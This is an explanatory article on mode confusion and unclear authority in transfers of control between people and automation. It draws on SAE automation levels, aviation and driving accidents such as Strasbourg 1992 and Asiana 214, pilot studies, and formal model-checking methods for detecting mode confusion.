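# Mode confusion and unclear authority when control passes between people and machines

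## Modes, levels of automation and transfers of control

Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode an automated machine is in or what that mode will do. It becomes dangerous when a person and a machine can both steer the same aircraft, ship, car or robot. In June 2026, a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on, as Condon (2026) reported in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found in the car's data that he had engaged the software and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) is a preliminary report and gives no cause. Pedal data cannot show what a driver believed, so the crash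 may or may not be a case of mode confusion. It still illustrates how hard it can be to say who is in control, because self-driving software can be on while a person is driving.

A related problem is unclear authority, which means that nobody has settled who may act, or who must, when something goes wrong. This can happen even when everyone knows what the machine is doing.

### Modes and supervisory control

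A mode is a machine state that determines how the machine responds to a given input or situation. On a household thermostat that controls both a boiler and an air conditioner, turning the dial up starts the boiler in heating mode but shuts off the air conditioner in cooling mode. Someone who comes home to a cold house in October because the thermostat is still in cooling mode has experienced a harmless form of mode confusion.

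Autopilots have many more modes than thermostats, and some of those modes share a control. On the Airbus A320, the pilot uses the same knob to enter an angle of descent in flight path angle mode and a rate of descent in vertical speed mode. The usual slope towards a runway is three degrees, which early versions of the panel showed as "-3.0". They showed a descent of 3,000 feet a minute as "-30". At an approach speed of 140 knots, a three-degree slope is roughly 740 feet a minute, so a pilot who enters the digits for that slope while in vertical speed mode descends about four times as fast as intended. This is a mode error, an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the active one.

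Cars also have such modes. Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, has a hands-required mode and a hands-free mode. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) lists different activation requirements and shows a different instrument display for each mode. Letting go of the wheel is intended use in the hands-free mode but misuse in the hands-required mode.

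In all these cases except the thermostat, the person's role is called supervisory control. The person sets a goal (an altitude, a speed, a destination) and watches while the machine acts. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that taking over is a primary task left to someone who supervises an automated system. It also cites repeated findings that people supervise badly, and a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that supported the "lumberjack hypothesis" (the taller the tree, the harder it falls). The hypothesis is that side effects such as poor human performance after a failure grow as a machine does more of the work. Automation therefore takes away much of the person's work but leaves the part that people do worst, which comes up when things are already going wrong.

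### Who must watch, and who must act

The usual vocabulary for automation in cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the latest edition of the engineering association's standard, which most people in the field call J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels. For questions of control, the more useful things to know about each level are who must watch the road and who must act when something fails. Popular accounts tend to focus instead on how much the car does.

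| Level | What the car does | Who must watch | Who must act when something fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 (conditional automation) | Drives itself within set conditions | Car | Person, after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | Drives itself within set conditions | Car | Car |
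| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Car | Car |

This test sorts the six levels into three groups. Up to Level 2, the driver must both watch the road and be the fallback, meaning whoever must act when the current controller cannot, however smoothly the car steers. From Level 4, the car has both duties. Level 3 splits them, so the car watches the road while the person, who may look away, is the fallback.

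SAE International (2016) explained in an earlier edition that driving and fallback are distinct functions, and that a system able to perform one cannot necessarily perform the other. A Level 3 system may handle all ordinary driving on a motorway but have no adequate response to the loss of a sensor. It then issues a takeover request, a signal for the person to resume control. Under ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), if the person fails to respond, the car may resort to a failure mitigation strategy, such as stopping in its lane. A person in a Level 3 car may read a book but may not sleep, because they must respond to takeover requests and, even without an alert, to evident vehicle malfunctions such as a burst tyre.

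The "set conditions" in the table are called the operational design domain. These are the conditions in which a feature's developers intend it to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. ISO/SAE International give the examples of a Level 3 feature for heavy traffic on freeways with fully controlled access and a Level 4 feature for one mapped-off city centre. The fallback is needed when the car leaves the domain, just as it is when something breaks down. A car in perfect working order can therefore need somebody to act when the freeway ends.

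A level belongs to the feature engaged at the moment, not to the car, so the same vehicle can leave a driveway at Level 0, run at Level 2 on the motorway and return to Level 0 at the exit. The driver's duties change with the level. This is one reason the levels, which engineers devised for talking to each other, serve drivers rather poorly. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use J3016 and found a gap between the standard and its audience, both in its clarity and in the topics it covers, but they add that a plainly better scheme is hard to find. Specialists also make mistakes with the levels. A review by Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues (2023), *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, describes Level 4 cars as driving unsupervised "under all conditions", which defines Level 5. The 2026 edition of J3016 has new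 one-line descriptions of the levels, meant to be easier to tell apart, with a warning in capitals that they are not the definitions.

The levels also describe only what each party is supposed to do. According to SAE International, a driver who ignores the road with cruise control engaged is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. Lu and colleagues built a simple model to describe what people and cars are actually doing at a given moment. It divides driving into steering, speed control and monitoring. Steering and speed control each have two switches, one for the driver and one for the automation. Monitoring has a value, alpha, which runs from 0 for a driver asleep at the wheel to 1 for a driver fully aware of what is going on. When the automation controls both steering and speed, the car is in State 3 if alpha is 1, State 4 if alpha is between 0 and 1, and State 5 if alpha is 0.

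Two drivers in identical Level 2 cars, one watching the road and the other reading messages, are at the same level of automation but in different states. After a crash, an investigator needs to know both the level and the state to establish who had the duty to watch the road and whether anyone was watching it. Alpha is a great simplification, since attention can hardly be reduced to one number, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out much of real driving.

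### Who starts a transfer, and who has control after it

A control transition is any change in who or what performs part of the task. When the driver of a Level 2 car looks away from the road at a phone, only the monitoring changes, so this is not a control transition, and the car may carry on as before.

Lu and colleagues classify control transitions by who starts the change and who has control afterwards, which gives four types. Most of the examples here involve adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down behind other vehicles.

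| | Driver has control afterwards | Automation has control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Driver starts it | The driver switches off adaptive cruise control on a quiet motorway | The driver switches adaptive cruise control on |
| Automation starts it | A traffic-jam assistant disengages because the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 10 to 30 seconds | The car brakes by itself because the driver has not reacted to a vehicle ahead |

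The two axes help show whether the party receiving control is prepared for it. A driver who decides to take the wheel is usually ready to drive, and a system that starts braking by itself has already computed that it should. In the other two cells, one party starts the change and the other receives control without having chosen to. A driver may be looking at the passenger when the traffic-jam assistant switches off. A driver who engages the automation on a snow-covered road has given control to a system less able to drive there. Lu and colleagues conclude that whoever has control before the change needs to make sure that the other party can drive and prepare it to take over. This is hard for a machine because it would have to find out what state the person is in.

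They then classify the transition as optional or mandatory. A driver may turn cruise control off out of preference, which is optional, or because the system has failed without warning, which is mandatory. In the second case, the driver must first notice the failure unaided. Transitions that the automation starts are always mandatory in this scheme, because software follows programmed rules, not preferences. If the car suggests a switch but the driver makes the decision, the transition does not count as started by the automation.

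Emergency braking does not fit neatly in its cell. SAE International excludes it from the levels of automation because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. Lu and colleagues count it as a transfer of control. The two positions are compatible because the car controls the brakes for a second or two while the person keeps the duty to drive.

A more serious limitation is that the scheme covers only successful transitions. Lu and colleagues deliberately left out failed attempts and mode errors, partly because an "intended" transition is hard to define formally. Their four cells sort ordinary transfers well but are less help with an accident in which a transfer failed halfway or happened without anybody noticing.

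Transitions also differ in how far ahead they can be foreseen. The car or the driver can anticipate a planned transition. For example, a motorway exit is on the map, and the driver must have the wheel by the time the car reaches it. Any trip that uses automation only on the motorway includes at least two planned transitions, one on entering the motorway and one on leaving it. A sudden transition is unexpected, as when the sensors detect a wreck in the lane ahead that the software cannot deal with, and the driver must take over.

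Researchers have studied planned and emergency transitions unevenly. Experiments in the late 1990s dealt with planned transitions, because engineers then imagined cars entering and leaving special automated lanes. In one of them, De Vos and colleagues (1997) found that people preferred to go from full automation to manual driving in one step rather than gradually. Lu and colleagues report that since about 2010 the typical experiment has simulated an emergency in which the driver receives a warning and must brake or steer within a fixed margin. Results about how long people need to take over come largely from these emergency experiments, so it would be rash to apply them to a driver with five minutes' notice of an exit. Emergencies are also hard because a sudden request takes drivers from having almost nothing to do to having too much. Another meta-analysis that Lu and colleagues cite found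 that drivers had a much lower workload at Level 3 than with adaptive cruise control.

### Five situations that look alike

An accident with an engaged autopilot can involve at least five different problems, so it is not necessarily a case of mode confusion. All of these problems can occur on an ordinary motorway drive.

Suppose a driver believes that the car is steering when only the cruise control is on. He takes his hands off the wheel and the car drifts out of its lane. He was wrong about the mode before he let go, and if a passenger had asked him then what the car was doing, he would have given the wrong answer.

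Mode confusion also includes false beliefs about what the active mode will do. Another driver might know, as the display correctly shows, that the car is both steering and controlling its speed, but wrongly expect it to stop for a stationary car at 70 miles an hour in the dark. This mistake can be fatal. In 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. The NTSB concluded that such circumstances were likely beyond the capabilities of the cars' collision avoidance systems. A larger or brighter mode indicator would not help this driver, because she has already read the existing one correctly.

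A third driver knows which mode is on and what it can and cannot do, but is not watching the road. This is automation complacency, and it mostly fits NTSB's account of the San Antonio driver, who was distracted by the infotainment screen, relied too much on the automation, and rarely glanced at the road. The line between this case and the previous one is not sharp. A driver may look away because he is bored or because he thinks the car will stop for anything, and a record of where he looked cannot show which. Ford's camera could not always detect even whether a driver was watching the road. In the Philadelphia investigation, NTSB found that the camera did not distinguish attention to the road from attention to an object in the same line of sight, such as a phone.

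The remaining two situations concern how control is arranged, regardless of what anyone believes about it. In one, two controllers act at once. In the model of Lu and colleagues, both switches of a pair are on, and each party's command carries a weight. Designers often intend this, as with a steering wheel that nudges the driver back into the lane. Such "shared control" may keep people more alert than automation that takes over the whole task. J3016 has no level for it. Problems arise when the driver steers one way, the motor pushes the other, and the driver cannot tell whose command carries more weight.

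Sometimes there is no controller. Both switches of a pair are off, and Lu and colleagues do not count this as a driving state because nobody is performing the task. The automation may then attempt a programmed manoeuvre, if it has one, to bring the car to a low-risk condition. A false belief can leave the car without a controller, as when the driver with his hands in his lap thought that the car was steering. But this can also happen when nobody is mistaken about the mode, for example if a driver faints at the wheel of a car with no automation.

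## Mode confusion and what it is not

In 1981 the psychologist Donald Norman listed mode errors among the basic kinds of human slip. Early researchers mostly had simple machines in mind, such as word processors. Someone who types text while the program is in command mode gets a strange result and usually notices at once, because a word processor does nothing until someone presses a key. Norman later wrote that one way to cause more errors is to "change the rules" from one mode to the next.

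In the early 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, applied the idea to airliner cockpits and found it too narrow. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, pointed out that an autopilot changes modes without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or when the pilot's settings would make it fly too slowly. A pilot can therefore be wrong about the mode without having touched anything, and the resulting error may be a failure to act. The pilot needs what they call mode awareness, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

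One of their examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft was in a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot holds the speed by lowering the nose. A pilot could enter this mode by pulling the altitude knob after choosing a lower altitude, or by pulling the speed knob while the aircraft was in a mode called expedite. Less obviously, the aircraft also switched to open descent if the pilot chose a lower altitude when it was within 200 feet of its target altitude and already levelling off. This indirect mode change contributed to the crash. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods infer from the pilot's actions that he must have been unaware of how close he was to the target altitude.

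Most indirect mode changes end less badly. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) collects several from pilots' own reports. In one, a first officer cruising at 34,000 feet cleaned the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold to climb. The crew did not notice the slow climb until an alert went off 250 feet higher. In another, turbulence from a preceding aircraft pushed a Boeing 737 out of the mode that follows a selected heading. The aircraft ended up about 70 degrees off course, and the crew learned of the mode change when air traffic control called to correct them.

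### Error, confusion and surprise

People who work on these problems use the terms loosely. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, treat "lack of mode awareness", "mode confusion" and "automation surprise" as different names for one class of problem. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, say that "automation surprise" is ill-defined but that everybody uses it. Keeping the terms separate is useful because they refer to different kinds of thing and require different evidence.

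A flight recorder can often capture a mode error, which is an action or a failure to act, but it cannot capture mode confusion, which is a belief. Rosenkrans quotes a two-part definition of mode confusion that covers a false belief about which mode is active and a poor understanding of how that mode behaves.

An automation surprise is an event in which the crew are surprised by what the automatic flight system does or fails to do (Woods and Sarter, 1998, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*). The false belief comes first and may last for many minutes. The surprise comes when the crew discover that something is wrong. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover this from the movement of the aircraft rather than from the displays, for example when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down or through the altitude where it should have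 levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover. They found the risk greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the crew have gaps in their knowledge of how it works, and the displays give weak feedback.

Mode confusion, mode error and surprise can each occur without the others. A pilot who knows that vertical speed mode is active may still dial in a number meant for the other mode out of habit, which is a mode error without confusion. A pilot may also be wrong about the mode for ten minutes, switch to another for unrelated reasons and never find out, which is confusion without error or surprise. An autopilot that disconnects because a sensor has failed will surprise a crew who were right about the mode until then.

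Complacency, or too little monitoring, can occur even when the operator's belief about the mode is correct. The two problems reinforce each other, though, since a pilot who seldom looks at the mode display is more likely to have an outdated belief about the mode.

Loss of situation awareness is much broader than mode confusion, covering terrain, traffic, weather, fuel and anything else a pilot ought to know about. A pilot who correctly believes that the aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet a minute, but does not know about the ridge ahead, has lost situation awareness without any mode confusion. Sarter and Woods regard "situation awareness" as just a label for a variety of mental activities and doubt that looking for the right definition will help. Mode confusion is easier to define because the pilot's belief can be checked against the state of the machine.

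### What pilots reported and what they did in a simulator

Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. The pilots also described particular incidents, and 28 of these reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. The most common was a switch out of vertical speed mode when the chosen rate of climb or descent took the airspeed out of its permitted range. The climb or descent could then change dramatically.

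Only 15% of the pilots surveyed replied, so the percentages may reflect the kind of pilot who answers questionnaires more than pilots in general. The incidents were more useful because Sarter and Woods could build an experiment around them. They also watched ten crews converting to the 737-300, who late in their training had the same kinds of difficulty that the experienced pilots had reported.

In the experiment, twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had already flown with computerised cockpits, for an average of 1,011 hours, and six had nearly finished training to switch to them. An instructor played both the other pilot and air traffic control. An observer recorded what each pilot did with the flight management system, the computer that stores the route and steers the aircraft along it. During quiet stretches, the pilots answered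 questions about what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next.

Fewer than six of the twenty had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. Problems arose mainly when the situation became unusual.

Just before take-off, the pilots had to explain how they would abort it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, advances the throttles to take-off power. A pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push them forward again. Sixteen of the twenty pilots left out the disconnection, although three of them remembered it when prompted. Of the four who included it, one did so only because he thought it was standard procedure. The pilots were answering a question, and nobody in the study aborted a take-off, but a later paper in the same NASA report describes the result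 as though they had failed to disconnect the autothrottle in a real attempt.

Eight of the twenty pilots selected the approach mode without first setting a lower altitude on the control panel, and then wondered why the aircraft did not descend. Seven pilots entered new targets without engaging a mode that would fly to them. This happened eleven times, nine of them among the six pilots in training. Sarter and Woods compare it to instructing a human colleague, who would understand that a new altitude is one to fly to. Some pilots took several minutes to notice that the signal guiding the aircraft down to the runway had failed, even though they were looking at the display from which the indications had disappeared.

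Many pilots were also unaware of these gaps. In the debriefings, pilots made comments such as "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods found more problems, and more serious ones, than the earlier surveys had led them to expect, especially among the experienced pilots. They suggest that pilots rely on a few familiar methods and so rarely run into the parts of the system they misunderstand.

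Mauro and colleagues later tested understanding on a larger sample. They gave airline pilots short accounts in which working automation did something unexpected, and asked them to explain why. Of 202 questionnaires, 178 were usable. The table shows the share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable.

| What the aircraft did | Pilots who explained it |
|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn towards it | 83% |
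| Kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude while it was levelling off | 49% |
| Flew straight on when the pilot selected a turn just after take-off | 48% |
| Did not join the approach to a new runway that the pilot had entered correctly | 29% |
| Missed the altitude limits of a correctly programmed descent | 21% |

The first case was easy because a pilot flying by hand could overshoot the beam for the same reasons. In the second, which has no equivalent in flying by hand, the autopilot had already entered the mode that captures the old altitude and no longer responded to the new one. The last two depend on flight computer calculations that pilots cannot see. Neither flying hours nor the source of a pilot's training predicted the scores, so more time in the cockpit does not seem to close the gaps in understanding. However, the questionnaire measured understanding on paper, and a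 pilot who cannot explain an event may still handle it competently.

### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 from Lyon flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of an Airbus A320-111 on Mt Sainte-Odile* records that 87 of the 96 people on board died. The French commission of investigation published its findings in the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

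The approach used a radio beacon that gave the crew their direction and distance but no guidance on height, so they had to set the descent themselves. According to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, the aircraft was at 5,000 feet and 11 nautical miles from the beacon when it began descending at 3,300 feet a minute. Two miles further on, it hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, when it should have been at about 4,300 feet and descending at 800 feet a minute.

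The A320's shared knob for angle and rate of descent is the most obvious possible cause. The early panel showed a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "-33" and an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3". At 140 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees means a descent of about 820 feet a minute, very close to the normal rate for that stage of the approach. These figures are consistent with the crew thinking they were setting an angle, but do not prove it.

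The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a summary by the United States aviation regulator, lists two hypotheses that the commission kept. The commission judged it "quite probable" that the crew had misunderstood the vertical mode or had set the wrong value. They could have misunderstood the mode because they forgot to change it or because they tried to change it and failed. The commission judged it "very improbable" that the control unit had malfunctioned, either through a faulty mode button or by corrupting the value the pilot had set.

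The explanations covered by "quite probable" do not all involve mode confusion. If the crew tried to change the mode and wrongly believed that they had succeeded, they were confused about the mode, but if they set the wrong number, they may have been right about which mode was active. A faulty button, though unlikely, would also have produced mode confusion, because a pilot who presses a button that seems to work believes that the mode has changed.

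In a passage that FAA (2022) reproduces in English, the commission rejected the theory that known faults in the distance-measuring equipment had occurred around the time the descent began. It learned of faults in A320 control units some months after the accident, which helps explain why it kept the second hypothesis despite thinking it very unlikely.

The commission also criticised the design without knowing which explanation was right. FAA (2022) reproduces its view that the control seemed "by its very nature" to favour mix-ups, and that the symbols on the main flight display were not the best for revealing them. The commission recommended showing the target value on that display as well. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* records that the commission considered the design partly suspect even allowing for a control-unit failure. In recommendations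 also reproduced in FAA (2022), it noted that the pilots had little experience of the aircraft type, with 162 hours for the captain and 61 for the co-pilot.

### San Francisco, 2013, and a ship off Samoa

The Strasbourg investigators had to guess what the pilots believed. The NTSB had more evidence in the case of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck the sea wall short of a runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot who was flying survived, so the NTSB could compare his account with the recorded data.

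The aircraft was too high on a visual approach, and the pilot selected a mode meant for changing altitude. The panel was set to 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb towards that altitude. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. This also switched the autothrottle to a mode called hold, in which it left the throttles where they were and no longer controlled the speed. None of the pilots noticed the change. The aircraft descended through the correct approach path with its engines at idle, and its speed fell to about 103 knots against a target of 137. The crew tried to climb away only when they were below 100 feet.

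The pilot expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft from getting too slow, and the NTSB concluded that he misunderstood how the system worked. His error fits both parts of the definition, since he did not know that hold had become active and was wrong about the protection he could count on. But the airspeed was on the display throughout. The NTSB's probable cause includes both the unintended loss of automatic speed control and the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed. The NTSB cited the system's complexity and its poor description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training as contributing factors. Mode confusion explains why nobody was controlling the speed, but the speed could fall so far because the crew also failed to monitor it adequately.

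The loss of HMNZS *Manawanui*, a New Zealand navy survey ship, is a simpler case. She ran aground off Samoa on 5 October 2024 and sank the next day, and all 75 people on board survived. When the navy announced the first findings of its court of inquiry that November, it said the crew had not realised the autopilot was still engaged. When the ship did not respond to their attempts to change direction, they thought the thruster controls had failed, and she carried on towards the reef. Their mistake about the mode led them to misdiagnose the problem, and a crew who think the thruster controls have failed will look for a fault instead of switching off the autopilot.

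### A cruise control that came back

The same trouble can occur in cars, with far simpler equipment. Andre and Degani describe an incident from Degani's own driving. On a rainy night, in slow traffic, he set the cruise control to 40 miles an hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator to drive at 60, which overrode the cruise control but left it engaged. After about ten miles he had forgotten the cruise control was on, and nothing on the dashboard showed it.

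He took an exit that ran downhill, then uphill, and ended in a curve at a busy intersection. He lifted his foot and let the car slow down, as he had planned. Just below 40 the cruise control took over again and the car surged forward. He lost control as it sped into the intersection, which was luckily empty.

Degani made an error of omission by failing to switch off a system he had forgotten. Andre and Degani add that knowing the system better would not have prevented the error. The car would keep slowing down if the cruise control was on with no speed set, but would stop slowing at 40 if a speed was set and the accelerator was overriding it. The switches looked the same in both cases, so even a driver who understood the system perfectly could tell which case he was in only by remembering what he had done ten miles earlier. Andre and Degani found this by mapping the machine's states and comparing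 them with what the driver could see, an early version of the formal methods for detecting mode confusion.

In both this incident and the Asiana crash, a person moved a control by hand and misjudged what the automation would do afterwards. The pilot wrongly thought that the automatic speed control was available, and the driver thought that it was off when it was only on standby.

### A label applied in hindsight?

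A serious objection to the idea of mode confusion is that the reasoning behind it can be circular. An investigator knows which mode was active and how the journey ended. The crew did something that makes no sense in that mode, so the investigator concludes that they must have believed they were in another one. But if the crash is the only evidence for the false belief, the belief cannot explain the crash, and "mode confusion" is just a more polite term for "pilot error".

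The history of the Strasbourg accident supports this objection to some extent. Rosenkrans cites a website, funded by the American regulator, that presents the mode mistake as a finding of the accident report. It says the crew commanded the steep descent unintentionally, believing that another vertical mode was active. The commission had kept this as one of several theories, but by 2008 it was being treated as fact, and the website counted the accident among its most compelling evidence that poor mode awareness can kill.

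Interviewing survivors is only partly helpful. Sarter and Woods warn that people who have misread a situation remember it through that misreading. Participants in research like theirs often have to see a replay of their behaviour alongside what was actually happening before they recognise the mistake. Woods and Sarter also describe how knowing the outcome misleads reviewers, who wonder how anyone could have missed information that looks important to them because they know what happened next.

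The better reply comes from experiments, in which the researcher knows the true mode and can find out what the participant believes before anybody knows the outcome. Finding out what the participant believes is difficult. Sarter and Woods reasonably give little weight to pilots' ratings of their own awareness, since a pilot who is wrong about the mode does not feel confused. Another method is to freeze the simulator, blank the displays and ask what is going on. That produces a direct answer, but the question may remind the pilot of something he would not otherwise have thought of. Sarter and Woods prefer to include events that pilots will handle differently depending on whether they are right about the mode, and to ask about their reasons afterwards.

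In their own experiment, eight pilots selected the approach mode and were surprised that the aircraft stayed level. The observer knew the real state of the system and saw both the action and the surprise, so could infer a false belief without a crash. Rosenkrans also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which the researchers caused vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Although the display announced every change in the normal way, 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path. That experiment provides stronger evidence of the true mode than of what the pilots believed, because a pilot might have noticed the change and strayed anyway, not knowing what to do about it.

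Mode confusion exists, and professional pilots are prone to it even when the equipment works. It is therefore a reasonable hypothesis after an accident in which somebody acted as if another mode were on, though it may not be the right explanation in a particular case. The experiments are small, and Sarter and Woods chose their tasks because they had caused trouble before. The finding that eight of twenty pilots made an error is good evidence that competent people can make it, but a poor guide to how often it happens on an ordinary flight.

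### Why incident counts give no rate

Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched a database of reports that American airline crews had filed about their own flights in 2012. They found 558 reports related to automation, of which 234 described a surprise. The surprise itself was an unexpected mode change in only 10 of these.

The ten cases are about 4% of the 234 reported surprises, but that figure is not a rate of mode confusion. Calculating a rate would require the number of flights or, preferably, the number of mode changes, and a collection of reports about things that went wrong provides neither. The ten cases are also a poor count of mode confusion, because Trippe and Mauro sorted the events by what surprised the crew. In 149 cases, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed, and some of these may well have begun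 with a misunderstood mode. An unexpected mode change caused by a failed component, however, need not involve any earlier false belief.

The missing reports are a bigger problem. Pilots can report only what they notice, and they are not always the first to notice even large events. In 63% of the surprises that involved a deviation from course, air traffic control spotted the deviation before the crew did. If confusion has no visible effect, nobody has anything to report. A crew may also decide that a brief, harmless surprise is not worth the paperwork. A rise in reports from one year to the next may be due to more confusion, more flights or a greater willingness to report.

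Trippe and Mauro found that 55% of the surprises came during arrival and approach and only 13% during cruise. But crews change modes and reprogram the computer much more often near the ground, so a given mode change may be no more confusing there.

A figure from Boeing does have the right sort of denominator, the number of mode changes. Rosenkrans quotes company researchers who wrote in 2004 that pilots fail to detect 30–40% of the mode changes shown on the main flight display, although a green box briefly highlights each one. But a pilot can miss a change on the display without being wrong about the mode. A pilot who expects the aircraft to level off at 10,000 feet may not look at the display when it does, but will still know which mode it is in.

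## Finding mode confusion by comparing two models

Designers can look for mode confusion before anybody has flown or driven a new machine. They describe how the machine works and how its operator thinks it works, run both descriptions on the same inputs, and look for a point where the results differ. They can do this before any accident, which avoids the problem of hindsight. However, the description of what the operator thinks is always partly a guess.

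### How the comparison works

A state machine describes the machine by listing the states it can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A smaller state machine represents the operator's understanding. It should be smaller because a pilot can fly with an autopilot without knowing everything that happens inside it.

Michael Heymann and Asaf Degani (the driver in the cruise control incident) studied how much the operator's model can safely leave out. Their paper *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* proposes a formal procedure for generating interfaces and user manuals. The analyst first groups the machine's states by what the operator has to tell apart. For example, a driver needs to know whether the car requires hands on the wheel, but not which radar is tracking the vehicle in front.

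The two state machines run side by side, and the operator's model is adequate if they never reach an "error", "blocking" or "augmenting" state. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) uses these terms in its survey of the field. In an error state, the operator's model puts the machine in the wrong group. In a blocking state, the operator can trigger a change that her model leaves out. In an augmenting state, her model includes a change that the machine will not make. The eight pilots who selected the approach mode and waited for a descent were in roughly this last situation.

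A program called a model checker searches for disagreements between the two models by trying the possible events in every order until it has visited every combination of states the models can reach. When it finds a disagreement, it prints the sequence of events that led to it. A test pilot in a simulator behaves more like a real pilot than any such model does, but has time to fly only a small fraction of those sequences.

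### A climb that did not stop at 5,000 feet

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) tried this on an event from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's capture function to stop the climb there. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a capture mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and disarmed the function. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode with nothing armed to stop the climb. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," although the function had armed and then disarmed. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

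Rushby's model of the autopilot has only two variables, the vertical mode and whether capture is armed. His model of the pilot has one, which is whether the climb will stop at the chosen altitude. It becomes true when the pilot arms capture and stays true until the aircraft arrives or the pilot cancels. The models agree as long as this holds:

pilot expects the climb to stop = (capture is armed OR the autopilot is in capture mode)

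The model checker found a sequence that breaks the rule in 0.24 seconds, on a desktop computer of the late 1990s.

| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects the climb to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | Capture | No | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts the vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

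The models still agree in the third row, because the autopilot is in capture mode, but not in the fourth.

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already analysed the same event by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its target altitude. When Rushby made that change, the search found a new disagreement, in which a pilot who chose altitude hold while climbing would disarm capture without expecting to. He undid that part of the repair, and the search found another disagreement. If the pilot pressed the capture button a second time while the aircraft was levelling off, capture disarmed but the aircraft levelled off anyway. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during capture, and the search found no more errors.

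Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might interfere with other things the autopilot should do. Even so, two experts had examined a tiny system by hand without reporting the altitude hold problem, which the program found in a fraction of a second. The case for automating the search is stronger for a real autopilot, which has far more modes.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's belief at random, which produced many errors. He then added a light that shows whether capture is armed and had the pilot check it before every action. Her belief was then correct after everything she did. But the modelled pilot never fails to look at the light, whereas real pilots miss many of the mode changes on their displays. Rushby built the model to explain the method, and he does not claim that it matches the real MD-88 autopilot.

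### A definition, and a wheelchair

Rushby's rule requires the two models to match exactly, which Bredereke and Lankenau argue is too strict. Someone who dials a phone number expects either a ringing tone or an engaged tone, so neither surprises her, but she would be surprised if her own phone started to ring. The machine can therefore do less than the user's model allows, as long as it does everything the model requires and nothing the model rules out.

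To make this exact, they describe behaviour by its traces, which are the possible sequences of events, and its failures. A failure is a pair (s, X), where s is a sequence of events and X is a set of events that may be unavailable after it. If M is the machine as the user perceives it and U is what the user expects, there is no surprise when

traces(M) ⊆ traces(U) and failures(M) ⊆ failures(U).

If either condition fails, the result is an automation surprise. Bredereke and Lankenau call it mode confusion only if it still occurs after both models have been reduced to what matters for safety. They trace mode confusion to four causes: the user misunderstands how the machine works, leaves out something relevant when simplifying, misses or misperceives an event, or makes a mistake in tracking the mode.

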